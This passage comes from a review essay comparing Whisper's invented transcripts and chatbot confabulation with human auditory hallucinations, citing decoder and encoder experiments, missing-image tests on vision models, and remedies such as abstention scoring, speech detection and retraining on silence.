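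Whisper can repeat phrases within a single transcript. After one speaker described Cinderella's arrival at the ball, Whisper added "And she's wearing a pretty dress. And she's wearing a pretty." Whisper also produces the same stock phrases for many unrelated recordings.

To document the stock phrases, Barański and colleagues assembled 301,317 recordings without speech, including animal noises, machines, artificial noise and silence. They removed music and anything labelled as containing a human voice, so any words in a transcript had to be invented. Whisper large-v3 produced words or numbers for 40.3% of the recordings, and 9.1% of these outputs contained loops. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of the outputs, "thanks for watching" made up 10.3%, and the ten most common outputs together made up more than half.

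The researchers attribute this largely to training on the transcripts of online videos. Some outputs are subtitle credits, such as "subtitles by the amara org community". In 2026, Zolkepli found that large-v3 still produced words for most near-silent recordings.

*Tailoring Cognitive Behavioral Therapy to Subtypes of Voice-Hearing* (Smailes, Alderson-Day and colleagues, 2015) offers two explanations for the repetition in heard voices. Some voices may be based on a memory, such as an abusive parent's words, and a memory stays much the same over time. Others may repeat because the person is constantly listening for a particular phrase. McCarthy-Jones and colleagues add a report of two patients whose voices repeated fixed phrases. Antipsychotic drugs did not help them, but the voices stopped after treatment with a drug for obsessions.

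In the explanations based on memory and on listening for a phrase, the repeated words matter to the person who hears them. Whisper's "thank you" reflects what was common in the training data and has no such connection with the speaker or the recording. Strangers get the same phrase for unrelated sounds.

Loops have even less in common with hearing voices. In Whisper, as in an LLM, each token depends partly on those before it, so a phrase that the software has written twice may become more likely to appear a third time. This repetition does not require sensory input, so it gives little reason to use different words for the two kinds of system.

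### Weak signals and missing ones

The most promising similarity is the link with a poor signal, because it also exists in people and has a plausible explanation. *Beyond Charles Bonnet Syndrome* cites a study of 1,007 people referred by their doctors for hearing tests. Of those with impaired hearing, 16% had experienced auditory hallucinations, rising to 24% of those with severe impairment. One explanation is that when the ears supply less information, the parts of the brain that process sound become overactive and fill in what is missing.

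De Boer and Sommer had earlier studied a related effect in people. *Auditory hallucinations, top-down processing and language perception* (de Boer, Linszen and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which 5,115 people in the Netherlands listened to a series of words and pressed a key whenever they heard "ijsje", Dutch for "ice cream". Some of the other words resembled it in sound or meaning. People who had hallucinated sounds in the past week pressed the key for wrong words more often than people who never had, but recognised "ijsje" about as well. The researchers concluded that expectations had more influence on what these people heard.

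Hallucination history accounted for less than 1% of the variation in false alarms. The participants were also responding to real words, so their mistakes are more like hearing "this guy" for "the sky" than hearing a sentence that nobody spoke.

For Whisper, it matters whether the speech is hard to hear or absent altogether. Barański and colleagues took 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds to them. They counted a transcript as containing an invention if it had a loop or a phrase from their list of common inventions:

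| Length of sound added before or after the speech | Speech itself left clear | Noise also laid over the speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% | 46.1% |

Noise over the speech had little effect on the number of inventions counted, but long stretches without speech had a large effect. The noise was moderate, and the count leaves out inventions that were not on the list. Atwany and colleagues also found little effect from mild noise, with hallucinations in 0.3% of large-v3's transcripts of clear audiobook recordings and 0.4% for a noisy set. However, the rate was 15.8% for recordings made in homes and 49.8% for audio that researchers had altered to mislead recognisers. A degraded signal can therefore produce inventions, but ordinary background noise does not necessarily do so.

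The length of a recording affects how often Whisper invents text, in a way that is hard to match with anything in people. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 recordings without speech, Whisper invented text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at 10 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. When it invented text for a recording cut to a new length, the text was the same as for the original in fewer than a third of cases. The particular sound therefore seems to have little influence on what Whisper writes. The researchers suspect that part of the increase in long recordings comes from extra rules Whisper applies after 30 seconds, the length of the segments it processes.

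Whisper can also invent text when the signal has not changed. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) tested written prompts meant to make it keep hesitations such as "uh". With one prompt, a transcript gained a sentence about picking the right suitcase. With another, a transcript ended with a video presenter's farewell, including "i'll see you in the next one". The recordings were the same, so a weak signal cannot be the whole cause, although this does not show which part of the network is responsible.

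### Which heard voices Whisper's errors resemble

One type of voice that McCarthy-Jones and colleagues propose has all three features that de Boer and colleagues point to: it is hostile, tends to repeat, and arises from an unclear signal. A person under stress becomes so alert to danger that they detect threats in ordinary noise. Smailes and colleagues give the example of a young man who hears an insult in the chatter of a crowd. But the explanation for these voices is an exaggerated response to threat, and de Boer and colleagues accept that Whisper does not process threats. The evidence that these voices form a separate type is also limited, and includes one small study that grouped voices by their features.

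Hallucinations after hearing loss are a better match. They don't need to be explained by threat, and patients typically report simple, harmless experiences such as faint voices or somebody calling their name, according to *Persistent auditory hallucinations despite hearing aid use in bilateral sensorineural hearing loss*. They can also be repetitive. *Musical Hallucinosis*, whose author has the condition, describes music that keeps intruding after hearing loss. A "thank you" in the transcript of a silent recording has more in common with these experiences than with the voices of psychosis. The comparison then covers the poor signal and some of the repetition, but not the harmful content.

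People who hallucinate after hearing loss, however, usually understand that the sounds are not real, whereas in Whisper's transcript an invented "thank you" looks the same as one that somebody said.

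## Whether Whisper's invented text comes from the audio or from language prediction

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) gives an example in which Whisper transcribed a recording of a jackhammer as "thank you". De Boer and colleagues consider such an error functionally close to a hallucination, because Whisper had a sound to interpret and reported words that were not in it. The main objection is that the sound may have had little to do with the words. Whisper's decoder is a language model that takes audio into account, and when the audio contains no speech, it may write something people often say, much as a chatbot supplies a plausible date for an unknown birthday. If so, "confabulation" would describe Whisper's error as well as it describes the chatbot's.

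A standard rule of probability helps to assess this:

P(text | audio) = P(text) × P(audio | text) / P(audio)

The first factor on the right is the language prior, and the second is the probability of the sound if somebody had spoken the text. If a sound is equally compatible with every text, the language prior alone determines the probability of each text. Whisper does not calculate these factors separately, but a well-trained recogniser's probabilities should agree with the rule.

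A silent recording is evidence that nobody spoke, because people who say "thank you" make a sound. Suppose that a recogniser initially gives "thank you" a probability of 90% and an empty transcript 10%, and that silence is 1,000 times as probable if nobody spoke as if someone said "thank you". The odds in favour of "thank you" are then 9 × 1/1,000 = 0.009, a probability below 1%. So even a very strong language prior should not produce words from a silent recording. When Whisper does so, it is giving too little weight to evidence it has, whereas a chatbot asked for a birthday that was not in its training data lacks evidence. A recording of a jackhammer is a harder case, because the noise could drown out a quiet voice.

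The objection would be stronger if recognisers without a language model did not invent fluent text, or if changing only Whisper's decoder stopped it inventing text. Evidence that the encoder represents certain noises as if they were speech, or that the invented words depend on the sound, would support de Boer and colleagues' view.

### Evidence from the decoder

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of people reading sentences aloud. In one condition they blanked out 30% of each recording, in several pieces, and counted the extra words in the transcripts. Wav2Vec2 has no language model and converts sound directly into letters. Its extra words were mostly phonetic garble, and fewer than 2% were in repetition loops. Whisper small added 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops.

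This suggests that loops come from a decoder that uses its own output as input. It does not show that a stronger language model leads to more invention. Five of the recognisers pass the audio to a complete LLM, and four of these appear here beside two versions of Whisper:

| Recogniser | Text-writing part | Extra words | Share in loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | Whisper's own decoder | 51,797 | 86% |
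| Whisper large-v3 | Whisper's own decoder | 10,365 | 35% |
| Granite-Speech 8B | LLM | 10,187 | 49–57% |
| Granite-Speech 2B | LLM | 7,689 | 49–57% |
| Canary-Qwen | LLM | 4,552 | 30% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | LLM | 1,353 | 3% |

Loops account for nearly all of the difference between the two Whisper models. Without them, Whisper small added about 7,300 words and large-v3 about 6,700. Qwen3-ASR added only about 1,300, although its decoder is a complete LLM. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the differences among the LLM-based recognisers to how much each one compresses the audio before it reaches the LLM. Granite-Speech compresses it most and has the most loops of the four. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of compression from that of the recognisers' different training data.

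A language prior is easier to see in one of their recordings that had nothing blanked out. A speaker with an Indian accent read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and Whisper large-v3 wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The transcript sounds a little like the original but is a much more common kind of sentence. This error, like writing "this guy" for "the sky", is closer to an illusion than to a hallucination.

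Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, looked for the parts of Whisper's decoder responsible for invented text. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of 8,732 short recordings of city noise. More than half of the transcripts consisted of the word "so", and 8.5% were longer than five tokens. A recogniser that converts sound directly into text, like Wav2Vec2, produced text for 13.52% of the same recordings. A recogniser can therefore produce false words without a decoder like Whisper's, but in this test it did so much less often.

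Whisper's decoder contains self-attention heads, which control how much each token already written influences the next. Other components bring in the audio. When the researchers switched off three of the 20 heads, the share of recordings with invented text fell to 24.10%. They conclude that these heads account for over 75% of the inventions, but the heads' effects are not additive. Switching off two of the three left more inventions than switching off one of those two alone, and switching off a fourth head raised the rate to 28.91%. Disabling a component can also stop an error that began elsewhere, just as cutting a loudspeaker's cable silences the hum from a faulty microphone.

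In their second experiment, the researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained only the three heads to write nothing in response to noise. Whisper then invented text for 15.51% of the noise recordings, while its word error rate on clear speech rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. The heads could hardly have learned this unless the encoder's output already distinguished most of the noises from speech. So before this training, the encoder's output usually contained evidence that nobody was speaking, but the decoder wrote text anyway. When the researchers trained the whole decoder on noise instead, Whisper almost never invented text, but it failed completely on speech.

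Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder's internal states while it was running. They first recorded these states for noises that led to text and for noises that did not. They then calculated the few directions in which the two groups differed most, and removed the part of each state h that lay along them:

new h = h − α (h Bᵀ) B

The rows of B are the directions, and α controls how much the method removes. Removing four directions from one late layer of large-v3, with α set to 1, reduced the rate of invented text on the city noises from 76.08% to 0.87%. The starting rate is lower than Wang and colleagues' 99.97% because it excludes text from segments that Whisper rejected as probably containing no speech.

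The method raises the probability of the "no speech" marker, so the software discards more transcripts. It also wrongly discarded 10.50% of recordings of clear speech. The four directions may therefore represent the decoder's estimate of how likely the audio is to contain speech, rather than a tendency to invent text. That estimate depends partly on the encoder's output, so a difference found in the decoder can still come from the audio.

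Some of the invented text clearly depends on the sound. Whisper transcribed a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog", which would be very unlikely if the encoder had passed on nothing about the barking. This output correctly names the sound, like a subtitle for deaf viewers, but a transcript should contain only spoken words. Neither "hallucination" nor "confabulation" describes it well. For a rooster, however, Whisper wrote "i'm the best", which has no obvious connection with the recording.

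### Evidence from the encoder

In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the encoder's activity predicts if Whisper will accept a noise as speech. They averaged this activity over each recording and trained a simple classifier on it. Given one noise that large-v3 accepted as speech and one that it rejected, the classifier ranked them correctly about 77% of the time on average across layers, compared with 50% by chance. The later layers gave the best results.

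The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, the tool that Ferrando and colleagues applied to LLMs, to break the activity into 10,240 components. When they shifted ten of these components at each of two late layers, the share of 26,963 test recordings that large-v3 accepted as speech fell from 86.88% to 27.33%. Aparin and colleagues conclude that the encoder's output already reflects whether Whisper will invent text, so the decoder cannot be the only source of the invented text.

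Their rate counts recordings whose transcripts would pass Whisper's filter, which uses the probability of "no speech" and the average probability of the tokens. It does not take into account what the transcript contains, so it measures invented text only indirectly. The change also made the transcription of real speech less accurate. The word error rate on clear English rose from 2.11% to 3.70%, and the character error rate on one Chinese collection from 9.29% to 59.92%. Part of the increase for Chinese came from the sparse autoencoders themselves, probably because their training data did not include Chinese speech.

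When the researchers made a similar change in the first encoder layer of Whisper small, the model accepted only 0.89% of the noises. But its word error rate on clear speech rose to 124%, which is possible because extra words count as errors. A low acceptance rate can therefore mislead, because damaging the encoder badly enough can stop Whisper from accepting noise without showing where the invented text comes from.

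The encoder and decoder may also divide the work less clearly than the objection assumes. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) examined 153 cases in which Whisper got a single word wrong, to study how sound and context compete. The researchers replaced the activity of parts of the encoder with activity from disruptive audio, and in many cases Whisper then transcribed the spoken word correctly. They infer that expectations based on meaning begin to influence the transcript in the encoder, before the decoder writes anything. This weakens the objection, because an expectation that changes how Whisper represents a sound is more like perception than a chatbot's guess about a birthday is.

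Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, studied what happens when a transcript loses its connection with the audio. They used two Conformers, recognisers with a different design from Whisper's. One converts the encoder's output directly into text, while the other also has a component that tracks the text written so far. They skipped one encoder layer at a time and counted the transcripts that diverged completely from the speech, mostly because no sequence of four words matched. Skipping a middle layer had little effect, but skipping the last one raised the share of such transcripts by 94 to 99 percentage points in the first recogniser and by 42 to 88 in the second, depending on the recording conditions.

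An LLM classified 354 transcripts from these experiments and found no fluent invented sentences. Without its last encoder layer, the first recogniser mostly wrote garble, such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter", and the second almost always got stuck repeating itself. So a recogniser that loses its connection with the sound will invent sentences only if it can still write fluently, as Whisper's decoder can.

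The unaltered Conformers sometimes invented fluent text. The second one turned "a lot of things about birds that still look like a dinosaur" into "other things about her that look like a diamond sword". But the LLM confirmed invented text in only eight of the 116 suspicious transcripts from this recogniser, and in one of the 185 from the first. Sayed and colleagues did not test Whisper, where the last encoder layer may matter less.

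Whisper's "thank you" therefore probably depends on both networks. For most noises, the encoder's output contains enough information to show that nobody is speaking, but the decoder gives this information too little weight and writes a common phrase. For some noises, the encoder's output may be misleading.

### Expectation in human hallucinations

One of the main theories of human hallucination also centres on the weight given to expectation. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, induced hallucinations by teaching people to expect a tone. They compared people who heard voices with people who did not, and split each group by whether its members had sought treatment.

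In the task described in *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk*, the experimenters first measured how faint a tone each participant could detect. Participants then completed 12 blocks of 30 trials. In each trial they saw a checkerboard, and a 1 kHz tone often played with it. The tone was at one of three faint levels, labelled 75%, 50% and 25% and adjusted to the person's hearing. The remaining trials had no tone and became more frequent as the task went on. Participants pressed a button to report whether they had heard a tone, and held it down longer if they were more confident.

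All participants confidently reported some tones that nobody had played, but people with a history of clinically significant hallucinations did so much more often. The researchers fitted a mathematical model of perception to the responses and inferred that people who hallucinated gave too much weight to what they expected relative to what they heard.

Whisper's training may have had a similar effect. Aparin and colleagues point out that its internet recordings can include silence, noise or music paired with arbitrary text. If many videos end in music while the subtitles read "thanks for watching", Whisper may learn to predict those words when there is music, as the participants learned to expect a tone with a checkerboard. If human hallucinations also come from giving expectations too much weight, tracing Whisper's invented text to a language prior does not rule out comparing it to hallucination.

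The theory has support but is contested. *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* describes experiments of this type as one of the main lines of evidence for it. But *Investigating the lateralisation of experimentally induced auditory verbal hallucinations*, which used a spoken word instead of a tone, found that hallucination-prone people reported fewer false perceptions, though the statistical evidence for this was uncertain. The researchers suggest that the training may have made everyone expect the word so strongly that individual differences disappeared.

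The comparison also depends on whether expectation affects perception or only the response. A participant who reports an absent tone may seem to hear it, or may only be more willing to press the button. In Whisper, the equivalent of seeming to hear it would be an encoder that represents a jackhammer much like a spoken "thank you". Aparin and colleagues compared noises only with other noises, so they did not test this. Wang and colleagues' second experiment suggests that this is not what usually happens, because the retrained heads could distinguish most noises from speech. In those cases Whisper resembles a participant who hears no tone but reports one because it was expected.

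If de Boer and colleagues use this reply, they also go beyond the limits of their comparison, because the reply concerns mechanism and they compare only behaviour. *Predictive coding and hallucinations*, a published comment on the experiment by Powers and colleagues, takes the opposite approach by looking beyond how symptoms appear and explaining them as changes in normal mental functions. Applied to machines, that approach would not clearly separate speech recognisers from chatbots. When a chatbot summarises a report and changes the date 2019 to 2021, its predictions may also have outweighed the evidence in the report.

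### Models that listen and converse

Some newer models answer questions about recordings, so they are both speech recognisers and chatbots. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 11 such models, "What does the speaker say in the recording?" about noise recordings that gave no basis for an answer. Ten of the models each gave an acceptable response in fewer than 9% of cases, including GPT-4o-Audio (6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2%), both now old. The other, Llama-Omni2, was right almost every time, but only 13% of the time when the question asked what a man or a woman said and the recording did not support the question.

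The scores do not show how many of the wrong answers contained invented speech. Any that did contained the same error Whisper makes, although an LLM made it in reply to a question. We could not decide what to call that error by saying that chatbots confabulate and recognisers hallucinate.

Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, produced a different error in the same kind of model. They played Qwen2-Audio recordings of people reading paragraphs aloud and asked it 235 questions that the recordings did not answer. Even when the prompt allowed it to say it did not know, the model answered 69.8% of them. In an earlier test with synthetic speech, it answered one such question by naming Johann Gutenberg as the printer of Luther's 1521 writings.

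The researchers also had Whisper transcribe the same recordings and gave the transcripts to a text-only LLM, which answered 67.7% of the unanswerable questions. The error does not seem to depend on hearing, since a model that received no sound made it about as often. Qwen2-Audio's internal state at the end of the prompt, after it had processed the question, also partly predicted which of these questions it would answer. The parts of its state that represented the recording did not help with this prediction. Qwen2-Audio's answers are closer to the invented dissertation title than to Whisper's "thank you", although it had a recording to listen to.

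In a system made of several parts, a transcription error by one part can still contribute to a confabulation by another. With synthetic voices, the text-only LLM answered only 11.1% of one set of unanswerable questions, but this rose to 65.9% when people read the same paragraphs aloud. The researchers attribute the difference to Whisper, which transcribed the human voices less accurately and, for example, wrote "Ontario" for "Monterey". Qwen2-Audio's rate did not change significantly with the type of voice.

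### Descriptions of missing images

Models that accept images can describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and left out the images. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described details of the missing images over 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind developers often use in tests, most of them did so 90% to 100% of the time.

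Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage and distinguish it from hallucination, a term they use for errors such as invented citations. A psychiatrist would probably swap the two terms, because the model describes something as visible when there is no stimulus, which is closer to a hallucination than a false citation is. But the model had no signal to misinterpret, so its description can come only from the question and from what it learned in training.

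A model can produce a convincing description of this kind from text alone. The researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On new questions it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, and some of its explanations read like those of models that had received the images. So a report that sounds like perception is weak evidence that any perception took place, even in the functional sense.

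However, the models may not just be pretending to have seen an image. GPT-5.1 answered fewer questions correctly when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that without this instruction, the model proceeds as if it had an image, and so uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing deliberately. They infer this from the answers alone, and the instruction could have lowered the scores for another reason, such as by making the model more cautious.

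A blank image is closer to a silent recording than a missing image is, because Whisper still receives a signal when the recording is silent. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on 19,004 examples that included related, unrelated and blank or noisy images. The models gave confident answers without relevant visual evidence at rates between 57.3% and 75.0%. The researchers could sort the images into these groups with 83.5% accuracy using information from a separate image-processing network, which they did not train further.

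*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses with and without an image to find answers that don't depend on the image it was given. A similar test would be useful for Whisper. If its decoder also wrote "thank you" without input from the encoder, the jackhammer probably had little effect on the words.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a result much like Wang and colleagues' retraining of Whisper. The researchers trained only small additions to the language part of a model, and the model stopped describing blank images as if they showed something. The image-processing part must already have supplied enough information to identify a blank image, so the original fault lay in how the language part used that information. The retrained model still made mistakes when given the wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray, and it sometimes refused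 to answer when the image was correct.

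## Remedies suggested by the comparison with psychiatry

The image model that researchers retrained to refuse questions about blank pictures also refused some questions about real ones. Many remedies for invented text have this side effect, because the easiest way to stop a system from inventing it is to make the system write less. De Boer and colleagues look to psychiatry for a more selective approach. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, teaches patients to weigh whether an experience is plausible. They suggest that models could likewise estimate their uncertainty and recheck their output. They also recommend extra computation, which they compare to sleep restoring a tired person's capacities. The other measures they list are document retrieval, checks by a second model, debate between models, prompt design and the temperature setting, which controls how random the choice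 of words is.

### Checking an answer before giving it

A patient might hear a neighbour's threats through the wall. A therapist might then ask what else could explain the voice and whether it continues when the neighbour is away. The aim is often to make the voice less frightening, whether or not it stops.

The proposal does not fit well with de Boer and colleagues' claim that LLMs confabulate, because therapists use CBT for hallucinations and delusions. In Schnider's theory, a patient has no opportunity to doubt a confabulation, so if the comparison held strictly, asking a chatbot to check itself would achieve little.

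Declining to answer whenever two answers conflicted reduced errors in Kalai and colleagues' test, but it also lost some right answers. Semantic entropy applies the same idea to ten answers. However, Kim and colleagues found that methods that inspect a finished answer corrected almost no errors, except a few that rewording could also correct. If a model never stored a birthday, checking its answer cannot supply the date, so the best possible result is "I don't know".

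Engineers had these methods before the comparison with CBT. All 14 that Kim and colleagues tested date from 2021 to 2025, and the Perspective appeared in June 2026.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how readily they decline with a set of questions called AA-Omniscience. The questions cover subjects such as law, health, business and software, and the models have to recall the answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

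hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This fraction excludes fully correct answers. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly and mostly declined the rest, not that half of its answers are false.

The rates vary widely. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. For the last three models, the published scores also allow a rough calculation of what happens to 100 questions:

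| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Opus 5.5 gives about eight times as many wrong answers as Argon, but also 17 more right ones. Which model is more useful depends on how serious an error is. If each wrong answer loses one point, Opus scores 48 and Argon 46. If each loses three points, Opus scores about 13 and Argon about 42.

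A low rate does not show that a model knows the answers, since a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's rate fell from 15% on the earlier version to 4% after the company removed questions that had become too easy. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%. Perhaps Argon attempted the easier questions more often and got some of them wrong.

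Developers' own figures can be very different. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% about three hours later. The choice of denominator explains only part of the gap to 51%. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of Artificial Analysis's earlier questions correctly, so its wrong answers made up about 19% of all questions (51% of the remaining 37%). The rest of the gap must come from the questions or from what each company counts as a hallucination.

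Comparing models on the same test is more informative. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92%, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) also recorded a modest rise in accuracy between the two. A new model can therefore guess much less without getting fewer answers right, although it is not clear from the scores which change in training was responsible.

Part of the remedy lies in how testers award points. Artificial Analysis (2025) adds one point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining. The company's overall index also discourages guessing. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on the 3,000 questions a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If a model answers half of the questions correctly and declines the rest, one more right answer adds 0.10/3,000 to its index, and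 one wrong answer subtracts the same amount (0.05/1,500).

This remedy is more like marking exams than therapy, because it changes what a developer gains from a model that guesses, whereas CBT changes how a patient interprets an experience. The test was also already in use in November 2025, seven months before the Perspective.

### Extra computation

An LLM can use more computation by writing out reasoning before it answers. Each additional token requires another run of the network, and the final answer can draw on everything written so far. The best evidence that this helps comes from Calderon and colleagues, who found that the strongest models they tested recalled many more of their stored facts when they could reason first.

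The benefit of more reasoning can level off. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the earlier version of AA-Omniscience at its "high" effort setting and 43 at the next setting up. This does not contradict Calderon and colleagues, who compared reasoning with no reasoning, because both of these settings are demanding. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were running at maximum effort when they recorded their rates of 59% and 50%, which shows that a model can use a lot of computation and still guess.

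The comparison with sleep is misleading. Sleep restores a capacity that a tired person has lost, but a network does not wear out with use, because its stored numbers stay the same however many questions it answers. Extra computation is more like giving someone time to search their memory than like letting them rest.

### Outside information and second opinions

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents or the web and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The model can then read Kalai's birthday instead of recalling it. In Kim and colleagues' tests, only methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected many confabulations, but even they corrected semantic illusions more often.

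Kim and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the added material contains the missing fact. The patient in Berne had a different problem, because he had the evidence in front of him and did not change his mind. The methods also added material about as often for errors the model could have corrected by itself as for errors it could not. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues examined, about 14 concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and about 10 of those had not first tried another wording, instruction or decoding setting.

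Retrieval also changes the kind of error that can occur. A model given a document can misreport it, as in Ji and colleagues' example of a summary that dates a vaccine to the wrong year.

A second model can check the first by answering the same question separately. This works best if the two make different mistakes. The largest Llama model that Tan and colleagues tested shared few of the errors that one Qwen model made every time, so comparing their answers would expose many errors that asking the Qwen model repeatedly would miss. The comparison would not show which model was right, and some disagreements would cast doubt on correct answers.

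In a debate, the models also see each other's answers, argue about them and may revise their own. This helps only if good arguments persuade the models more often than bad ones do. A debate between models as suggestible as Bard could spread an error as easily as it could correct one. De Boer and colleagues' comparison offers no way to predict which would happen, but it does give a reason for caution, since they count changing an answer under leading questions as a symptom.

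### Prompts and temperature

Prompt design is the easiest measure to apply. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, permission to say "I don't know" turned most confabulations into admissions of doubt. However, a prompt cannot add knowledge. Simhi and colleagues' instruction to be factual corrected very few errors about facts a model did not know. A prompt can even lead Whisper to produce invented text, such as the sentence about a suitcase.

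Temperature changes the probabilities from which the software picks the next token. At temperature T, the new probability of each token is proportional to

(old probability)^(1/T)

Suppose a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, and gives the right answer, G12C, a probability of 60% and the wrong one, G12D, 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares both numbers and rescales them, which gives 69% and 31%. At a temperature close to zero, it always picks G12C. If the model had favoured G12D instead, the same setting would have produced the wrong answer every time.

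Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. When Kim and colleagues varied the decoding settings, Llama produced exactly the same text only 34% of the time, but its answers kept the same label 85% of the time, so most of the changes were in wording.

Temperature has no obvious counterpart in psychiatry. Developers could adjust it long before anyone compared chatbots with patients, and the comparison does not help them choose a value.

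### Filters around Whisper

Checking only whether the text is plausible would catch loops and absurd sentences, but it would miss the phrases that Whisper invents most. Whisper writes "Thank you" partly because people say it so often, which also makes it plausible, so only the recording can show that nobody said it.

In voice-activity detection, a separate program marks the stretches of a recording that contain speech, and Whisper receives only those. Zolkepli offers indirect evidence that this should help a great deal. He ran Whisper large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and kept those on which it got stuck in a loop, or wrote words when Silero, a speech detector, found no speech. He kept 54.7% of the clips from AudioSet, which come from YouTube and often have heavy background noise. He kept 0.41% of those from GigaSpeech, which also includes YouTube recordings but consists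 of segments cut to contain speech. Sound quality may explain some of the difference.

A detector cannot solve the whole problem, because Whisper also invents text when somebody is speaking, as it did with the cooking instructions in Koenecke and colleagues' interviews. A detector may also miss a quiet speaker, and Whisper would then never receive that person's words.

Whisper's own software has several thresholds for rejecting text. Besides the filter that uses the "no speech" marker, it can reject text that compresses unusually well, which is a sign of repetition. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program companies use to run models for many users, does not offer these settings. His tests left out some of Whisper's usual safeguards, so his rates may be higher than users of the standard software would see.

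A stricter threshold removes more invented text, but also more speech that is hard to recognise. Steering Whisper's activations had the same drawback, causing the software to discard about a tenth of clear recordings.

Another option is to delete known phrases from the finished transcript. On 4,421 recordings without speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs and 72.1% of the turbo variant's exactly matched an entry in a list that Zolkepli had compiled from earlier collections. But about a fifth of the models' outputs for clips with speech from the same collection also matched an entry, and a list that blocks "thank you" everywhere will delete it when somebody really says it.

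None of these filters changes the model. Zolkepli argues that a similar weakness affects newer recognisers trained on Whisper's transcripts. Their developers usually filter out invented text first, which makes the training data more accurate but leaves hardly any recordings for which the correct transcript is empty. The new model therefore has little opportunity to learn to write nothing.

### Training Whisper to tell speech from silence

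The obvious remedy is to add such recordings to the training data. Mesolitica, which develops Malay speech recognition, did this with Whisper turbo. Zolkepli tested the result on 42 clips of room noise, covering six noise levels at seven lengths each. The original turbo model produced words for 25 of the clips, and Mesolitica's version did so for seven.

Mesolitica's version also lost real speech. In a test with 6,267 recordings of short spoken phrases, it recovered 41.1% of the phrases, against 68.0% for turbo. It wrote nothing for 58.0% of recordings in which somebody repeated a word or phrase. However, Mesolitica had also specialised the model in Malay, and its accuracy in most other languages fell sharply, so training on silence and noise may not be the only cause of the lost speech.

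Zolkepli therefore ran a more controlled experiment. He retrained large-v3 in 33 pairs of runs with identical settings. For one model in each pair, 77% of the training recordings had no speech and an empty transcript, and the rest contained Malay speech or repeated phrases. For the other, he added 22,845 recordings in which synthetic voices spoke phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", each with its correct transcript. The second model thus had examples of when to write these phrases and when to write nothing.

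The version he considers best had the spoken phrases. It wrote words on one of the 42 silent clips (2.4%), where the original large-v3 had done so on 26 (61.9%). It also recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. The table compares it with its twin and with a pair in which the retraining could change more of the network:

| Version of large-v3 | Words on recordings without speech | Spoken phrases recovered | Word errors in English | Character errors, average of 58 languages |
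|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Best version, with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| Its twin, without them | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
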